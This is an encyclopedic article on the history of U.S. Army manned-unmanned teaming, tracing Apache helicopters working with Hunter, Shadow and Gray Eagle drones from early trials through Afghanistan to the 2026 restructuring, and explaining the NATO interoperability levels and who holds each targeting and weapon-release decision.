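# Manned-unmanned teaming from the Apache and Gray Eagle to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

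## What manned-unmanned teaming is and which decisions it divides

In manned-unmanned teaming, a crewed aircraft and one or more drones work on a single mission, and the crew receives data from the drones or directs them. Armed forces shorten the name to MUM-T, and newer texts prefer "crewed-uncrewed teaming". In the United States the practice developed around the AH-64 Apache, a two-seat Army attack helicopter, and the MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a propeller-driven drone that carries cameras, radar, a laser and Hellfire missiles. The Air Force has since applied the idea to jets. In June 2026 it ordered production of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly with piloted fighters.

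The Army's definition of manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T) has narrowed. A 2013 strategy briefing, reproduced in the U.S. Army's *Aviation Digest* (2014), included soldiers, ground vehicles, robots and sensors as well as aircraft. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-04* (2020), the service's main aviation manual, limits the term to helicopters and drones that manoeuvre together to scout, guard and attack. Soldiers used the term even more loosely. Capt. Jeff Meinders, who coached visiting units at an Army training centre in Germany, wrote in the 2014 *Digest* that when he asked maintenance crews what a MUM-T aircraft was, he got about as many answers as there were people he asked.

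Teaming differs from remote control from the ground, although most teams include both. An aircraft commander flies the Gray Eagle from a ground control station, where a payload operator works its cameras and laser. When those two send video to a headquarters, they are just flying a drone. Teaming begins when the crew of another aircraft receives the video or gives the drone a task, while the ground crew stays at the controls. Sean Gilpin of the Army's Apache office told UPI in 2014 that the ground operator gave the Apache a third crew member. Two contributors to the *Digest* called "unmanned" a misnomer for the same reason.

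A team has a crewed lead, meaning the piloted aircraft and the people in it who direct the drone, and an uncrewed partner, which is the drone. The partner's software may do nearly all of the flying, but the drone is still a partner as long as the lead can give it a new task. A drone working alone is not teamed, because it follows a route and sensor plan loaded before take-off that no one in a nearby aircraft can change.

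### Why a crew wants a drone

Helicopters are loud, and Meinders noted that even a distant one can send insurgents running for cover among civilians. With a drone ahead, the helicopter can wait out of earshot and out of range of enemy weapons while its crew watches the drone's video. Vergun (2014), in *Apache-UAV teaming combines 'best capabilities of man, machine'*, reported one pilot's tactic of sitting behind a mountain, letting drones go forward to find the targets, and firing missiles over the top. The pilot also described waiting on the flight line until the drones had looked the area over, which saves fuel and reduces exposure. Van Riper (2014), in *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability*, described a 2013 test in which an Apache crew received Gray Eagle video from more than 100 km away and used it to direct artillery onto a target without leaving its assembly area.

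An armed drone also brings more weapons. The Williams Foundation (2017), an Australian air power institute, pointed out that the drone can keep providing fire support after the helicopter has used up its missiles, can carry different warheads, and can hit targets beyond the helicopter's reach. If the drone is shot down, no crew is lost with it.

In spring 2012 the Army flew 28 mock battles in the California desert, some with support from a Gray Eagle, using five new-model Apaches and five older ones. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that teams in the new model with useful live video from the drone found targets and fired from farther away than teams in the older helicopters, and succeeded in more missions. Because these teams differed in both helicopter and video, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the drone.

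Manned-unmanned teaming demands more of a crew's attention. At the Army's training centre in California, Maj. Michael Humble saw junior pilots quickly become overloaded when they had to watch drone video on top of sensors they were still learning to use. The Army has continued with teaming, and its stated reasons have hardly changed. *New capability gives Apache ability to control complex unmanned systems* (Skelley, 2026) describes small drones that an Apache launches in flight, and lists greater distance from threats as one of their main advantages.

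### The five levels of interoperability

In 2004, according to the JAPCC, a NATO air power study centre, the alliance ratified the first edition of STANAG 4586, a standard for the interfaces between drones and control stations. The standard grades what a station other than the drone's own can receive or control. The steps are the levels of interoperability, and for a helicopter crew they come to this:

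| Level | What the helicopter gets | What its crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone video or data, relayed through the ground station | Look at the relayed picture |
| 2 | Video and data straight from the drone | Watch live in the cockpit, store targets from the video, swing the helicopter's own sight to the same spot |
| 3 | Control of the payload | Point the drone's camera and laser |
| 4 | Control of the drone in flight, except launch and landing | Send it along a route, change its speed, put it in an orbit |
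| 5 | Control of launch and landing | Handle the whole flight |

European Security & Defence (2019) adds a "Level X" for one crew that controls several drones. The older AH-64D Apache can carry a receiver for level 2, while the AH-64E can carry a two-way link, in a pod above the rotor, for levels 3 and 4. The ground crew handles launch and landing.

An Apache pilot must ask the drone's ground operator for a level of control. The operator holds all five levels throughout, Lt. Col. Ed Vedder told an audience, as Vergun reported. Vedder's battalion was the first to demonstrate the pairing of the AH-64E and Gray Eagle. To steer the drone, the pilot draws waypoints, requests level 4, and can send it along the route once the operator agrees. The pilot normally returns control soon afterwards.

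The Army and DOT&E describe each level as including the ones below it, so a crew at level 4 controls both the flight path and the sensor. But NATO revised the definitions in the third edition of the standard, making the levels independent of one another and separating control of a sensor from control of the aircraft. The same number can therefore refer to two different arrangements.

A rated level also does not guarantee working control. In the 2012 trials, crews could always get the Gray Eagle's video but had some difficulty taking and keeping control of its camera. Level 3 needs a much stronger signal than level 2 because more data has to pass. Seven years later, DOT&E still judged teaming to be of limited effectiveness in tests of the newest Apache. The Army called teaming that version's "most revolutionary feature" in a statement quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Army AH-64E V6 Apaches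 Validated in Massive Counter-Drone Drill* (2025).

Accounts of the levels differ most on weapons, which have no level of their own. NATO counts weapons as payload, along with sensors, chaff and pamphlets, so by that definition level 3 might include the drone's missiles. AIN's *Latest Apache Helicopter Controls Unmanned Aircraft* (2012) interprets it this way, and Vergun defined level 3 as the point at which the Apache pilot can fire one. DOT&E, by contrast, put the word "sensor" in brackets after "payload", and the Army instructor who described Apache training in the *Digest* mentioned only sensor control. Other reports don't make the distinction. TWZ's *This Is What The AH-64 Apache’s New Extended Rotor Mast Does*, for example, lists sensors, flight paths and weapons together. A crew that can steer a drone may have no means of firing its missile. A crew that does have the means still needs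 weapon release authority, the right to order that a particular weapon be fired, and a data link does not provide that authority.

### The five decisions

Because a level leaves so much unsaid, it is better to ask of any team, whether of helicopters or jets, who makes each of five decisions:

- who sets the flight path
- who points the sensors
- who picks the target
- who releases the weapon
- who can abort, or take control back

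The answer to each may be the crewed lead, someone on the ground, or software, and it can change during a flight. Interoperability levels cover the first two. The rest depend on orders, training and law, including the Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons.

Suppose an Apache is hovering behind a ridge while a Gray Eagle circles over the valley beyond, where a truck is carrying a mortar. The Gray Eagle will keep a laser pointed at the truck, and the Apache will fire a Hellfire missile that homes in on the laser spot. Army crews call this a remote engagement. The decisions in this example are divided as follows.

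| Decision | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path of the drone | Ground crew | Ground crew | Apache crew |
| Camera and laser | Ground crew | Apache crew | Apache crew |
| Target | Ground crew finds the truck, Apache crew confirms it on video | Apache crew | Apache crew |
| Release of the Apache's missile | Apache crew, after clearance from the ground command | Apache crew, after the same clearance | Apache crew, after the same clearance |
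| Abort or take back | Apache crew can hold fire; ground crew can move the laser | Apache crew can do both; ground crew can reclaim the drone | Apache crew can do both; ground crew can reclaim the drone |

At level 2, the payload operator has to describe the truck well enough for the Apache crew to be sure that both are looking at the same one. Cole Milstead, who wrote training courses for Gray Eagle units, gave the example of picking out a white taxi among many white cars. Level 3 removes that problem because the Apache's gunner searches with the drone's camera, using the hand controls that work the helicopter's own sight. At level 4, the crew can also move the drone when a hill or a wall blocks the view.

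Level 2 also divides the decisions in a strike awkwardly. Frank Capri, who ran the Army's course for gunnery instructors, described a similar strike in the *Digest* and asked, "Who is the final weapons release authority?" In his view, the crew that launches the missile is responsible for what it does. But the drone operator sees the target and typically has to judge which missile suits it, and operators in some brigades had no gunnery training. The crew behind the ridge could avoid relying on a stranger's judgment only by leaving cover to aim for itself, which would defeat the purpose of using the drone.

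Once a crew has fired a laser-guided missile, it can no longer hold fire, but whoever controls the laser can still abort the shot by moving the spot away from the target while the missile is in the air. In a training shot in Afghanistan in May 2014, the flight lasted 19 seconds. At level 2, the person controlling the laser is on the ground.

If the drone carries the missile instead, the release row changes. The ground crew fires it at level 2, but accounts of the scale differ on who fires it at levels 3 and 4.

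Crews often take over less than a high level allows. Milstead thought the ground crew should nearly always keep control of the flight path because of airspace limits. Milstead also expected Apache crews to hold level 3 or 4 for only minutes, while ground crews would have control for hours. Vedder's pilots usually left the drone to its operators because the operators were good at it. Breaking Defense (2015) reported a battalion commander's remarks that Apache crews in Afghanistan mostly worked with drones by talking to their operators on the radio.

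### Links, software and test flights

Software does not appear in that table. The software holds the drone on its waypoints and turns the camera to a map reference when the drone reaches a checkpoint, but a person chose the waypoints and the reference. Every choice travels over the data link, the radio connection that carries commands to the drone and video back. When the connection fails, which is called lost link, the drone does what people programmed it to do. Under the NATO standard, the operator picks this response, such as flying a set route home, while planning the mission.

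In November 2014 the Defense Department announced a drive for new military technology, soon known as the Third Offset Strategy, and Deputy Secretary Robert Work made human-machine teaming one of its main themes. By then, Army helicopter crews had been working with drones for about a decade.

Teaming is harder for fighters than for helicopters because a pilot alone in a jet cannot give a drone's camera the attention that an Apache's second crew member can. The jet programmes therefore hand more of the work to software, which they divide into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and follows a commanded path. Mission autonomy turns a task, such as patrolling an area or engaging a track, into manoeuvres, sensor use and weapon steps. The two can come from different companies. For the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force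 advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes mission autonomy as "software sold separately". According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, the aircraft makers are responsible for fitting both kinds into the airframe.

Much of the early testing of such software took place on a surrogate, an existing aircraft that stands in for a future drone. A surrogate often carries a safety pilot, who can take over from the software during a test. On other flights, the safety pilot sits on the ground. A safety pilot aboard the surrogate can take control even if every link fails, but the drone will have nobody aboard to do this.

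## Apache crews and drones from the first trials to Afghanistan, to 2014

Army helicopter crews steered drones in trials years before crews in combat could see a drone's video. The equipment for steering drones reached Afghanistan in 2014, but the first crews who had it there still worked with drones mostly by video and radio.

### The Hunter trials

The first trials used the RQ-5 Hunter, a propeller-driven reconnaissance drone that the Army flew over the Balkans and later Iraq. The Federation of American Scientists' *RQ-5A Hunter / AH-65A Apache Video in Cockpit* (1999), an Army briefing slide, describes a link that gave an Apache crew the Hunter's video when the aircraft were within 10 km of each other.

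In 2000 the Army moved on to having helicopter crews control drones, in its Airborne Manned-Unmanned System Technology (AMUST) project. The aviation journalist Ramon Lopez reported that operators at a ground station at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, handed control of a Hunter drone to the crew of an AH-64D. The crew sent the drone to scout a route and then stationed it as a screen 10 km ahead of the helicopter. They found and identified targets 30 km away. Project officials said the pilots could control the drone without too much effort.

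*Manned-Unmanned Teaming of Aircraft* (McLaughlin, 2013), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, describes another AMUST test, which it dates to 2001. An Apache crew controlled the drone's flight path and cameras for 76 minutes, though McLaughlin was not quite certain that these results belonged to that test. If they did, the crew held control far longer than the few minutes that Cole Milstead, the Gray Eagle course writer, later thought likely in practice.

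The co-pilot gunner, who sits in the Apache's front seat, controlled the drone. *Hunter standoff killer team (HSKT) ground and flight test results* (Moreland, Ennis and colleagues, 2007) describes two pieces of software that the project added next. The Warfighter's Associate helped the Apache crew control the Hunter and took on some of the pilot's regular duties. The Mobile Commander's Associate did similar work aboard a Black Hawk helicopter fitted out as a flying command post.

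The Hunter Standoff Killer Team, which followed, was meant to take these tools from the test range to soldiers and to bring in Navy and Air Force fighters to attack targets that would soon move. FlightGlobal reported that the demonstration stalled because the Army's Hunters and most of its Apaches were in Iraq. In April 2005, at a naval air station in Maryland, the command Black Hawk sent target data to a Navy F/A-18 and an Air Force F-15E over Link 16, a jam-resistant military data link. According to NAVAIR's *Hunter Standoff Killer Team ACTD Success*, this was a first, but all the aircraft were on the ground.

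The live firing took place in April 2006 at Fort Hood, Texas. One Apache crew controlled a Hunter drone, which marked targets on the range with its laser, and a second Apache fired four Hellfires at them, all direct hits. Space War's *NGC-Led Joint Industry-U.S. Army Team Receives Award For Hunter UAS Demonstration* (2006) calls it the first time that operational personnel had used a complete team tactically outside the test environment. The account relies on Northrop Grumman, which had a leading role in the project, and gives no figures for failed attempts or dropped links.

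The Army separately tested control of a drone's own weapons. McLaughlin records that in December 2004 the Vigilante, an unmanned helicopter, fired four unguided rockets in Arizona while controlled from a console aboard a Huey helicopter flying nearby.

### Drone video in combat

The Apaches fighting in Iraq had none of this equipment. Their crews relied on a drone operator to describe the target by radio (Henry, 2008, *Apache Helicopter Pilots Get Visual Aid*). Tim Owings, deputy manager of the Army's drone programme, told Magnuson that several engagements there had shown that Apache crews did not know enough about their surroundings (*Aerial drone sensor data now linked to Apache helicopters*).

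The Army's quick remedy was a kit called VUIT-2, which gave the AH-64D drone video at level 2 but no control of the drone. Engineers first demonstrated it on 31 January 2008 by streaming video to an Apache from a Shadow, a drone smaller than the Gray Eagle. The kit could also receive video from fighter jets' targeting pods and send the Apache's own sight picture to soldiers on the ground. Lockheed Martin (2009) said the kit had gone from design to production in less than seven months. The 1-10th Attack Reconnaissance Battalion took it to war in late 2008, and the battalion's brigade commander said in the company's release that the kit had "proven its worth in combat operations".

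Maj. Michael Humble had a worse experience with it. In September 2009 his company took over from a company of that same battalion at a base in Iraq and received eight Apaches with the kit. In the Aviation Digest (2014), Humble called the drone video "basically useless" because the crews couldn't talk to the payload operator. They had to pass messages through a headquarters that was in touch with the operator by text chat, and by then it was usually too late to hand over a target. Most of the ground units he supported couldn't receive the Apaches' video because they lacked a terminal or the right antenna.

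### The 2011 exercise and the radio problem

In September 2011 the Army flew helicopters and drones together at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah in an exercise called the Manned-Unmanned Systems Integration Capability (MUSIC). Apaches and OH-58D Kiowa Warriors, scout helicopters the Army would soon retire, flew with Hunters, Shadows, Gray Eagles and two types of small drone, the Raven and the Puma. *Battlefield Vision Brings Together Army Aircraft* (Hawkins, 2011) describes three scenarios, two of surveillance and one of reconnaissance and attack, which followed four weeks of rehearsals.

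The helicopters' role was to share video. According to Shelton's *Manned Unmanned Systems Integration* (2011), a Kiowa crew watched a Hunter's video and relayed it to a ground terminal 22 km away, along with the helicopter's own sight picture. The Apache also sent video to a terminal. The advances in drone control were on the ground. Soldiers steered the larger drones' cameras with video terminals that until then could only receive. A controller built for the small Raven pointed extra cameras on a Gray Eagle's wings. Operators at one ground station flew a Shadow, a Gray Eagle and a Hunter, one after another by Shelton's account and "simultaneously" by Hawkins's. Shelton's account is more likely, since it also describes each drone's own station handing it over in turn.

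McLaughlin, citing the trade press, writes that the drone operators also passed control to the helicopter pilots. Shelton's detailed list includes only video for the helicopters, and the systems it describes aboard them were level 2 equipment. The exercise was therefore good evidence that many types of aircraft could exchange pictures through common equipment after long rehearsal, but weak evidence about whether pilots could control drones from a cockpit.

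Five months later, Humble watched Task Force 2-17, a helicopter unit with its own Shadows, solve the problem that had spoiled the video in Iraq. At the Army's training centre in California, the unit used a radio relay aboard the drone to put its operators on the helicopter crews' frequency. In one mock battle, the Apache crews sat at their base watching the Shadow's video and talking to its payload operator. The enemy began a mortar attack on an outpost at 22:14. The Shadow found the mortar team 15 minutes later, and the Apache crews stored the team's position from the video. They reached the outpost at 22:35 and destroyed the mortar team within five minutes.

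Only two of the task force's six Apaches could receive drone video, so a Shadow might fly with a pair that couldn't see its video. The relay sometimes jammed the frequency with an open microphone. When a link failed, crews tended to try to fix it and then carry on without the drone.

AH-64D crews in Afghanistan had a lighter successor to the kit, built into the Apache's own systems. Capt. John Bolton reported in the Aviation Digest that one battalion had launched more than 45 times against insurgents collecting hidden weapons, destroying over 30 motorbikes. The crews watched the suspects before take-off and could be airborne within ten minutes of an alert. One helicopter with a receiver could pass the picture to its wingman. Some sources also sent metadata giving the camera's position and direction, which the Apache's computer could use to turn the helicopter's sight to the same spot. Bolton's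 main example used a tethered surveillance balloon as the source. For this kind of mission, the crews needed a good picture and someone to talk to, and gained little from being able to steer the camera.

### What the AH-64E added

The AH-64E, first called the Apache Block III, let its crews send commands to drones as well as receive pictures from them. It uses the Tactical Common Data Link, which needs a clear line of sight between the aircraft.

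The antenna and its electronics sit above the rotor in a doughnut-shaped housing, a unit the Army calls the UAS Tactical Common Data Link Assembly (UTA). AIN reported in 2012 that the Apache's Longbow radar, which is mounted in the same place, had an identical housing and shared half of its components with the UTA. A helicopter can carry the radar or the UTA, but not both. The Army planned to give each battalion of 24 AH-64Es nine radars and nine UTAs and leave six helicopters with neither, so 15 of the 24 would not be able to control a drone.

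Van Riper, the Army's product manager for Apache sensors, put the link's range at more than 50 km. In *Apache Block III Aircraft Tests New Technology* (Osborn, 2009), another programme manager said that reaching several miles beyond the helicopter's own sensors also lets the crew see a target from a different angle.

In November 2011 an Apache crew controlled the camera and flight path of a Gray Eagle while both aircraft were in the air. Apache crews had already controlled drones in flight during the Hunter trials about a decade earlier, although Shephard Media's *Apache controls Gray Eagle UAV* reported the manufacturer's claim that the 2011 flight was the first time. After the Army's 2012 trials in California, senior officers told AIN that the gunners had controlled the drone easily. Testers at DOT&E were less satisfied and asked the Army to find out why the link kept dropping.

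To take control of the drone's camera, the gunner first brings up its video on one screen and a digital map of the area on the other, then asks the ground operator for level 3. The data link and the operator's approval have to come in the right order, and crews who practised on the ground in Afghanistan needed several attempts. Once the request succeeds, the crew can also use the drone's line of sight to aim the Apache's weapons.

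To control the drone's flight path, the gunner draws a route and requests level 4. The drone must stay inside a block of airspace that planners approved beforehand. To hand the drone back, the gunner gives up level 4 and the ground operator resumes control.

Milstead listed reasons for an Apache crew to take control of a drone, and most involved problems with controlling it from the ground. A mountain might block the ground station's signal to a drone flying under cloud. An enemy might jam the satellite link. A brigade with 12 Gray Eagles had only six ground control stations, so an Apache could control a drone that had no station available. Satellite links also add a delay, which matters when the target is moving.

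### The first AH-64E deployment

The 1-229th Attack Reconnaissance Battalion, from Washington state, received its first AH-64E in January 2013, according to Defense Daily's *Army's Newest AH-64E Apache Helicopter Achieves IOC*. *Army's First AH-64E Unit Deploys to Afghanistan* (2014) reported that the battalion took 24 AH-64Es to Afghanistan in March 2014, when the Army had about 100 Apaches there. Most of the others were AH-64Ds.

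The crews arrived with 40 hours of classes on drones and 18 hours in a simulator, but they had not done a full live rehearsal with a Gray Eagle because no drone with the right link was based near them. In May two AH-64Es and 20 people went to a base in western Afghanistan to spend a week with a Gray Eagle unit. Its operators knew their drone well, but nobody had trained them to set up a link with an Apache. The drone operators briefed attacks in the nine-line format for air support from any service, while the Apache crews were used to the Army's shorter five-line format, which the team adopted.

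### A shared Hellfire shot

The week ended on 12 May with the laser-guided shot mentioned in the previous section, in which the Gray Eagle marked a target for an Apache's missile. Chief Warrant Officer Steven Frazee, an instructor pilot in the battalion, described it in the Aviation Digest as a combat first for the pair, although the target was on a training range. Together with the article there by Frank Capri, the gunnery instructor, Frazee's account gives these steps:

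1. The Apache crew works out where the drone is and brings up its video.
2. The payload operator on the ground finds a target and reads the Apache crew the five-line attack briefing.
3. The two crews confirm the laser code. This is a pattern of pulses that the missile looks for, so that it follows the right laser.
4. The Apache crew identifies the target on the video and checks that the area is clear. A fan-shaped symbol on the cockpit map shows the safety zone for the shot.
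5. The Apache crew fires and calls "Rifle" over the radio, with the missile's time of flight.
6. The payload operator keeps the laser on the target until the missile hits.

As in the level 2 truck example, the Apache crew decided whether to fire and the payload operator controlled the laser. In Capri's version, the drone's operators also relayed the command post's permission to fire to the crew. At Fort Hood in 2006, by contrast, one Apache crew had controlled the drone and its laser while another fired.

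An Apache crew can also guide a Hellfire fired by a Gray Eagle's ground crew, because the missile can home in on a laser spot from another aircraft. Milstead noted that the drone's Hellfires reach farther than the Apache's and can turn to hit a target behind the drone.

Firing a missile at a target marked by a drone depends heavily on the radio. During Task Force 2-17's live firing in California, a Shadow drone marked a target for one Hellfire. Then the drone's radio relay stuck open, and the Apache crews marked the targets for the remaining missiles themselves.

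### How crews used the drones

The battalion's commander, Lt. Col. Davis, told Breaking Defense that drones helped its Apache crews in some 60 percent of their direct-fire missions. Crews took control of a Gray Eagle's sensors less often. They had practised controlling the drone's flight path before they deployed but never did it in Afghanistan. The 60 percent appears to cover any kind of help, including from Predators, Reapers and small ScanEagles, whose operators the crews could only talk to, so it is weak evidence about the AH-64E's new controls.

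Davis also said that the 24 Apaches had flown nearly 11,000 combat hours between March and November, with 87 percent of them fully fit for missions. Fox News' *Commander* seems to give the same total for all the unit's helicopters, which included 15 Kiowas and 10 Black Hawks. That reading fits better with AIN's *Apache ‘Guardian’ Earns Praise In Afghanistan* (2014), which put the AH-64Es' total at 1,700 hours by late June. To reach 11,000 on their own, they would have had to fly about four times as much per month from then on.

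Crews made limited use of the controls partly because the Gray Eagle's airworthiness release, which sets out what the Army permits an aircraft to do, barred in-flight control above level 2 except at the training centre in California. The crews in western Afghanistan therefore tried level 3 only on the ground. The Army lifted the restriction around July, and the battalion began level 3 training in the middle of that month. For roughly the first half of the deployment, its crews could not take over a drone's camera in flight, even though they had the equipment.

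The rule doesn't explain why nobody used level 4 after July. Milstead had found that few Gray Eagle operators liked the idea of giving up control, and some pilots preferred to leave the drone with them. One pilot told Vergun that ground operators kept to their task and were "not chasing every shiny object". Practice was also hard to arrange at home. Another pilot, from the battalion's base, said civil airspace restrictions ruled out live training with drones there, which left only simulators.

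The battalion also had no drones of its own, so crews improvised link-ups with whatever was available. Sometimes an Apache crew met a drone only on reaching the target area, and sometimes one happened to be working nearby. "It all depended on who showed up," Davis said. Crews who met this way had not briefed or rehearsed together, and the battalion had learned during its week in western Afghanistan how much briefing and rehearsal it took to use drones for more than video.

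## Army teaming after the scout helicopter, 2014 to 2026

While Apache crews in Afghanistan worked with whatever drone was available, the Army was reorganising its aviation at home to pair Apaches with drones. In 2014 it began to retire its scout helicopter, the OH-58D Kiowa Warrior, and gave the scouting to squadrons that had both Apaches and drones. By 2026 it had retired the smaller of the two drone types, moved to stop buying the larger one, and made plans to take the Apaches out of those squadrons too.

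### Replacing the Kiowa

Maj. Gen. Kevin Mangum, who ran the Army's aviation centre, argued for replacing Kiowa scout helicopters with Apaches and drones in a January 2014 speech reported by the U.S. Army (2014). Modernising the Kiowas would have cost more than $10 billion. A study begun in 2010 had found that a mix of AH-64E Apaches and drones was the best option for armed scouting. The Army could not afford enough Apaches then, but a smaller Army would need fewer. Mangum expected 698 Apaches, working with Gray Eagles and the smaller Shadow drones, to meet about 80 percent of the scouting requirement.

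The change was part of a wider plan, the Aviation Restructure Initiative. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the plan in *Force Structure* (2015). The Army wanted to cut nearly 800 older helicopters and about 10,700 posts, and expected to save roughly $1 billion a year. It also wanted all the National Guard's Apaches, and the Guard objected. GAO found the Army's cost figures good enough for comparing its plan with the Guard's alternative, but of limited value for predicting actual savings. GAO compared costs and numbers of available units, but did not examine how well an Apache and a drone could scout.

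The Army cancelled the Kiowa's upgrade in March 2014 and started retiring the helicopters a month later, according to the U.S. Army's *OH-58D Kiowa Warrior*. McLeary (2014) described the planned replacement in *Scout Mission Compromised by Funding Cut*: a squadron of 24 Apaches with 12 Shadows, alongside a company of Gray Eagles. Pate (2014) reported in *Aviation Restructure Initiative* that the first two brigades were due to start converting that September. In theory, the new structure solved the problem of improvised link-ups, because Apache crews would belong to the same squadron as the Shadow operators.

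However, the Shadow still lacked the data link it needed to team with the Apache. McLeary obtained draft budget documents in which the Army had cut $60 million of research money for the link. Programme managers warned that the cut "prevents software modifications needed to enable manned-unmanned teaming with Apache". The Army was therefore retiring its scout helicopter before it had secured the money for part of the replacement.

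### The aviators' objections

Swinney (2014), an Army aviator, made the main objection to scouting with drones in *An Attack Reconnaissance Helicopter for Tomorrow's Conflict*, which calls them wonderful at surveillance but poor at reconnaissance. Surveillance means watching a place, while reconnaissance means working out how an enemy vehicle relates to the ground and to everyone else nearby. Swinney thought a helicopter crew close to the scene could pick up details that a drone crew would miss, and doubted that drones could operate freely where the United States did not control the air. Swinney also considered the Kiowa too small, too old and too easy to shoot down, and accepted the Apache and drones as a cheap stopgap, but wanted the Army to invest in a new helicopter.

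In *Paradigm Shift*, Commerford worried more about the people. Attack and scout pilots learn different habits, and the Army risked losing the scouts' close working relationship with soldiers on the ground. A drone's camera gives a narrow "soda straw" view, and the Apache's closed cockpit also limits its crew's view. Kiowas also deployed faster. A transport aircraft could deliver a whole troop of them ready to fly soon after landing, while the same number of Apaches took much longer.

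Defense Daily reported that the National Guard's association compared scouting in an Apache to scouting in an Abrams tank, though the association was also fighting to keep the Guard's Apaches. Senator Roger Wicker raised the long-term cost of pairing Apaches with drones at an April 2014 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2015* (2014).

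### Too little practice

Commerford had urged the Army to test the new teams thoroughly in training so that their weaknesses did not first appear in combat. But many Shadow operators were getting little flight training. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) included an Army review of 65 Shadow units that were not deployed. In fiscal year 2014, 61 of them were at the two lowest levels of training, meaning they were untrained in at least one essential task. Those 61 had flown an average of 150 hours, but a unit needed 340 to move above those levels. Operators told GAO that they spent much of their time on guard duty, cleaning and lawn care. One had flown 36 training hours in three years, although the requirement was 24 a year.

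Deployed units did far better, with 11 of 13 at the top level. The figures measure teaming only indirectly, because they cover flying hours in general and many Shadow units answered to ground commanders rather than Apache squadrons. Still, operators who hardly flew at home had few chances to practise with a helicopter.

The shortfall continued into the 2016 fiscal year. GAO's January 2017 follow-up, also titled *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, reported that 68 of 78 Shadow units at home averaged only 79 hours in the first nine months, a rate of about 105 for the full year. Army officials blamed poor facilities, a lack of airspace and the inability to fly more than one drone at a time. Some units found ways round these limits. For example, staff at the training centre in California launched drones and then passed control to operators in Texas.

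Reliability was another obstacle. In the U.S. Army's *Aviation Restructure Initiative allows UAS workhorses to remain aloft*, an official named von Eschenbach said that the reliability of drones had to get closer to that of crewed aircraft if the Army wanted fewer restrictions on flying them at home.

In 2024, ten years after the Army had made teaming the basis of its scouting, Apache pilots were also short of practice. Chief Warrant Officer Ryan Gabrukiewicz, who oversaw flying standards in an Apache battalion, said that new pilots had read about teaming in handouts but "never actually get to do it" (AviationPros, *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones*, 2024).

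### The Dugway shot of October 2020

In October 2020, test crews at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah used an AH-64E Apache, a Shadow and a Gray Eagle together in a live missile shot. According to the U.S. Army, the Apache pilot took level 3 control of the Shadow and used its camera to look for the target and its laser to mark it. The Gray Eagle then fired a Hellfire, which hit the target more than 15,000 feet below. A few days later, the three aircraft repeated the shot with a small glide weapon instead of the Hellfire.

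In Afghanistan in 2014, a Gray Eagle marked the target with a laser and an Apache fired at it. At Dugway, the Apache crew used a Shadow to guide a missile fired by a Gray Eagle, so the helicopter did not need to be within missile range of the target. The Apache crew had level 3 control of the Shadow, so the Shadow's ground crew still flew it. The Army did not report who ordered the Gray Eagle to fire, so the test does not show whether an Apache crew can release a drone's weapon.

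The shots also showed that the Shadow had acquired the link that the 2014 budget drafts had put in doubt. Manufacturers' engineers took part in the shots, which were meant to check whether the three aircraft still worked together. The shots are therefore good evidence that the equipment was compatible, but little evidence of what an ordinary squadron could do.

### The Army takes the team apart

The Army phased out the Shadow less than four years later, in 2024, calling it "not capable" on a modern battlefield. Former operators had called it a flying lawnmower because of its noise. Col. Nick Ryan, who managed the Army's drone requirements, admitted that soldiers were left with "not much capability" in the meantime.

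That left the Gray Eagle, but the Army did not have enough of them. Gabrukiewicz's crews had worked with Gray Eagles in the Middle East in 2023 and valued the 20 to 30 minutes of information they got before reaching an objective. But he expected Apaches to team with each other for most missions. In a live firing in South Korea, he had used video from another Apache to hit a target he never saw himself.

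The Army had been developing the kind of helicopter Swinney wanted, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft. It cancelled the project in February 2024 after spending about $2.6 billion. GAO's *Future Vertical Lift*, published in March 2026, gives cost as the main reason, because buying both this helicopter and a new transport aircraft would have taken nearly the whole aviation budget. Army leaders had also concluded that the new scout would see only slightly better than cheaper systems already in development.

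At first the Army planned to rely on the Shadow's replacement, the Future Tactical Uncrewed Aircraft System, but in 2025 it cancelled the competition for that aircraft as well, under a reorganisation called the Army Transformation Initiative. The initiative also barred further purchases of Gray Eagles and called for retiring the AH-64D, leaving only the newer AH-64E. Breaking Defense's *Army general says deep aviation cuts aren't set in stone* (2025) reported that Maj. Gen. Clair Gill, who then ran the aviation centre, told reporters the Army "might even walk something back". Ryan pointed out that the Army could keep and upgrade the Gray Eagles it already had.

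Army leaders also told GAO that they would move the AH-64Es out of the air cavalry squadrons, which do the scouting, and use them only for attack. Drones would do the deep reconnaissance. The plan reversed the central decision of 2014. Task & Purpose's *Army pilots face low morale and 'survivor remorse' amid massive cuts* reported a plan to close 11 of the squadrons and cut nearly 6,500 active-duty aviation posts. Officials told GAO that the changes made under the initiative were not final and depended on the 2026 budget.

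### Air defences and cheap drones

Ryan told Breaking Defense that the Gray Eagle had become so vulnerable because its sensors can see about 15 km at most. That was enough in Afghanistan, where it could circle directly above a target and nobody could shoot it down. Against an enemy with good air defences, the large, slow drone has to fly within missile range to see its targets. If its operators keep it back, it can no longer look ahead of the helicopter, which was the reason for pairing them.

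The war in Ukraine made this problem hard to ignore and suggested cheap drones as an answer. Gertler, an analyst, told The War Horse that the many surface-to-air missiles there threatened helicopters. Ryan visited the front in 2024 and described a 15 km stretch where drones on both sides would find and kill anyone who stepped outside. Army leaders told GAO that drones with sensors and weapons had proved able to reach farther than a crewed scout, at lower cost and risk. An army can also accept losing a cheap drone sent into missile range more readily than losing a Gray Eagle.

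Ryan replied that the problem was the sensors, not the aircraft. In a 2025 Army exercise, new sensors on the Gray Eagle worked at ranges of more than 200 km. A drone fitted with them could stay well back, but it would then be watching from behind the helicopters instead of scouting ahead of them.

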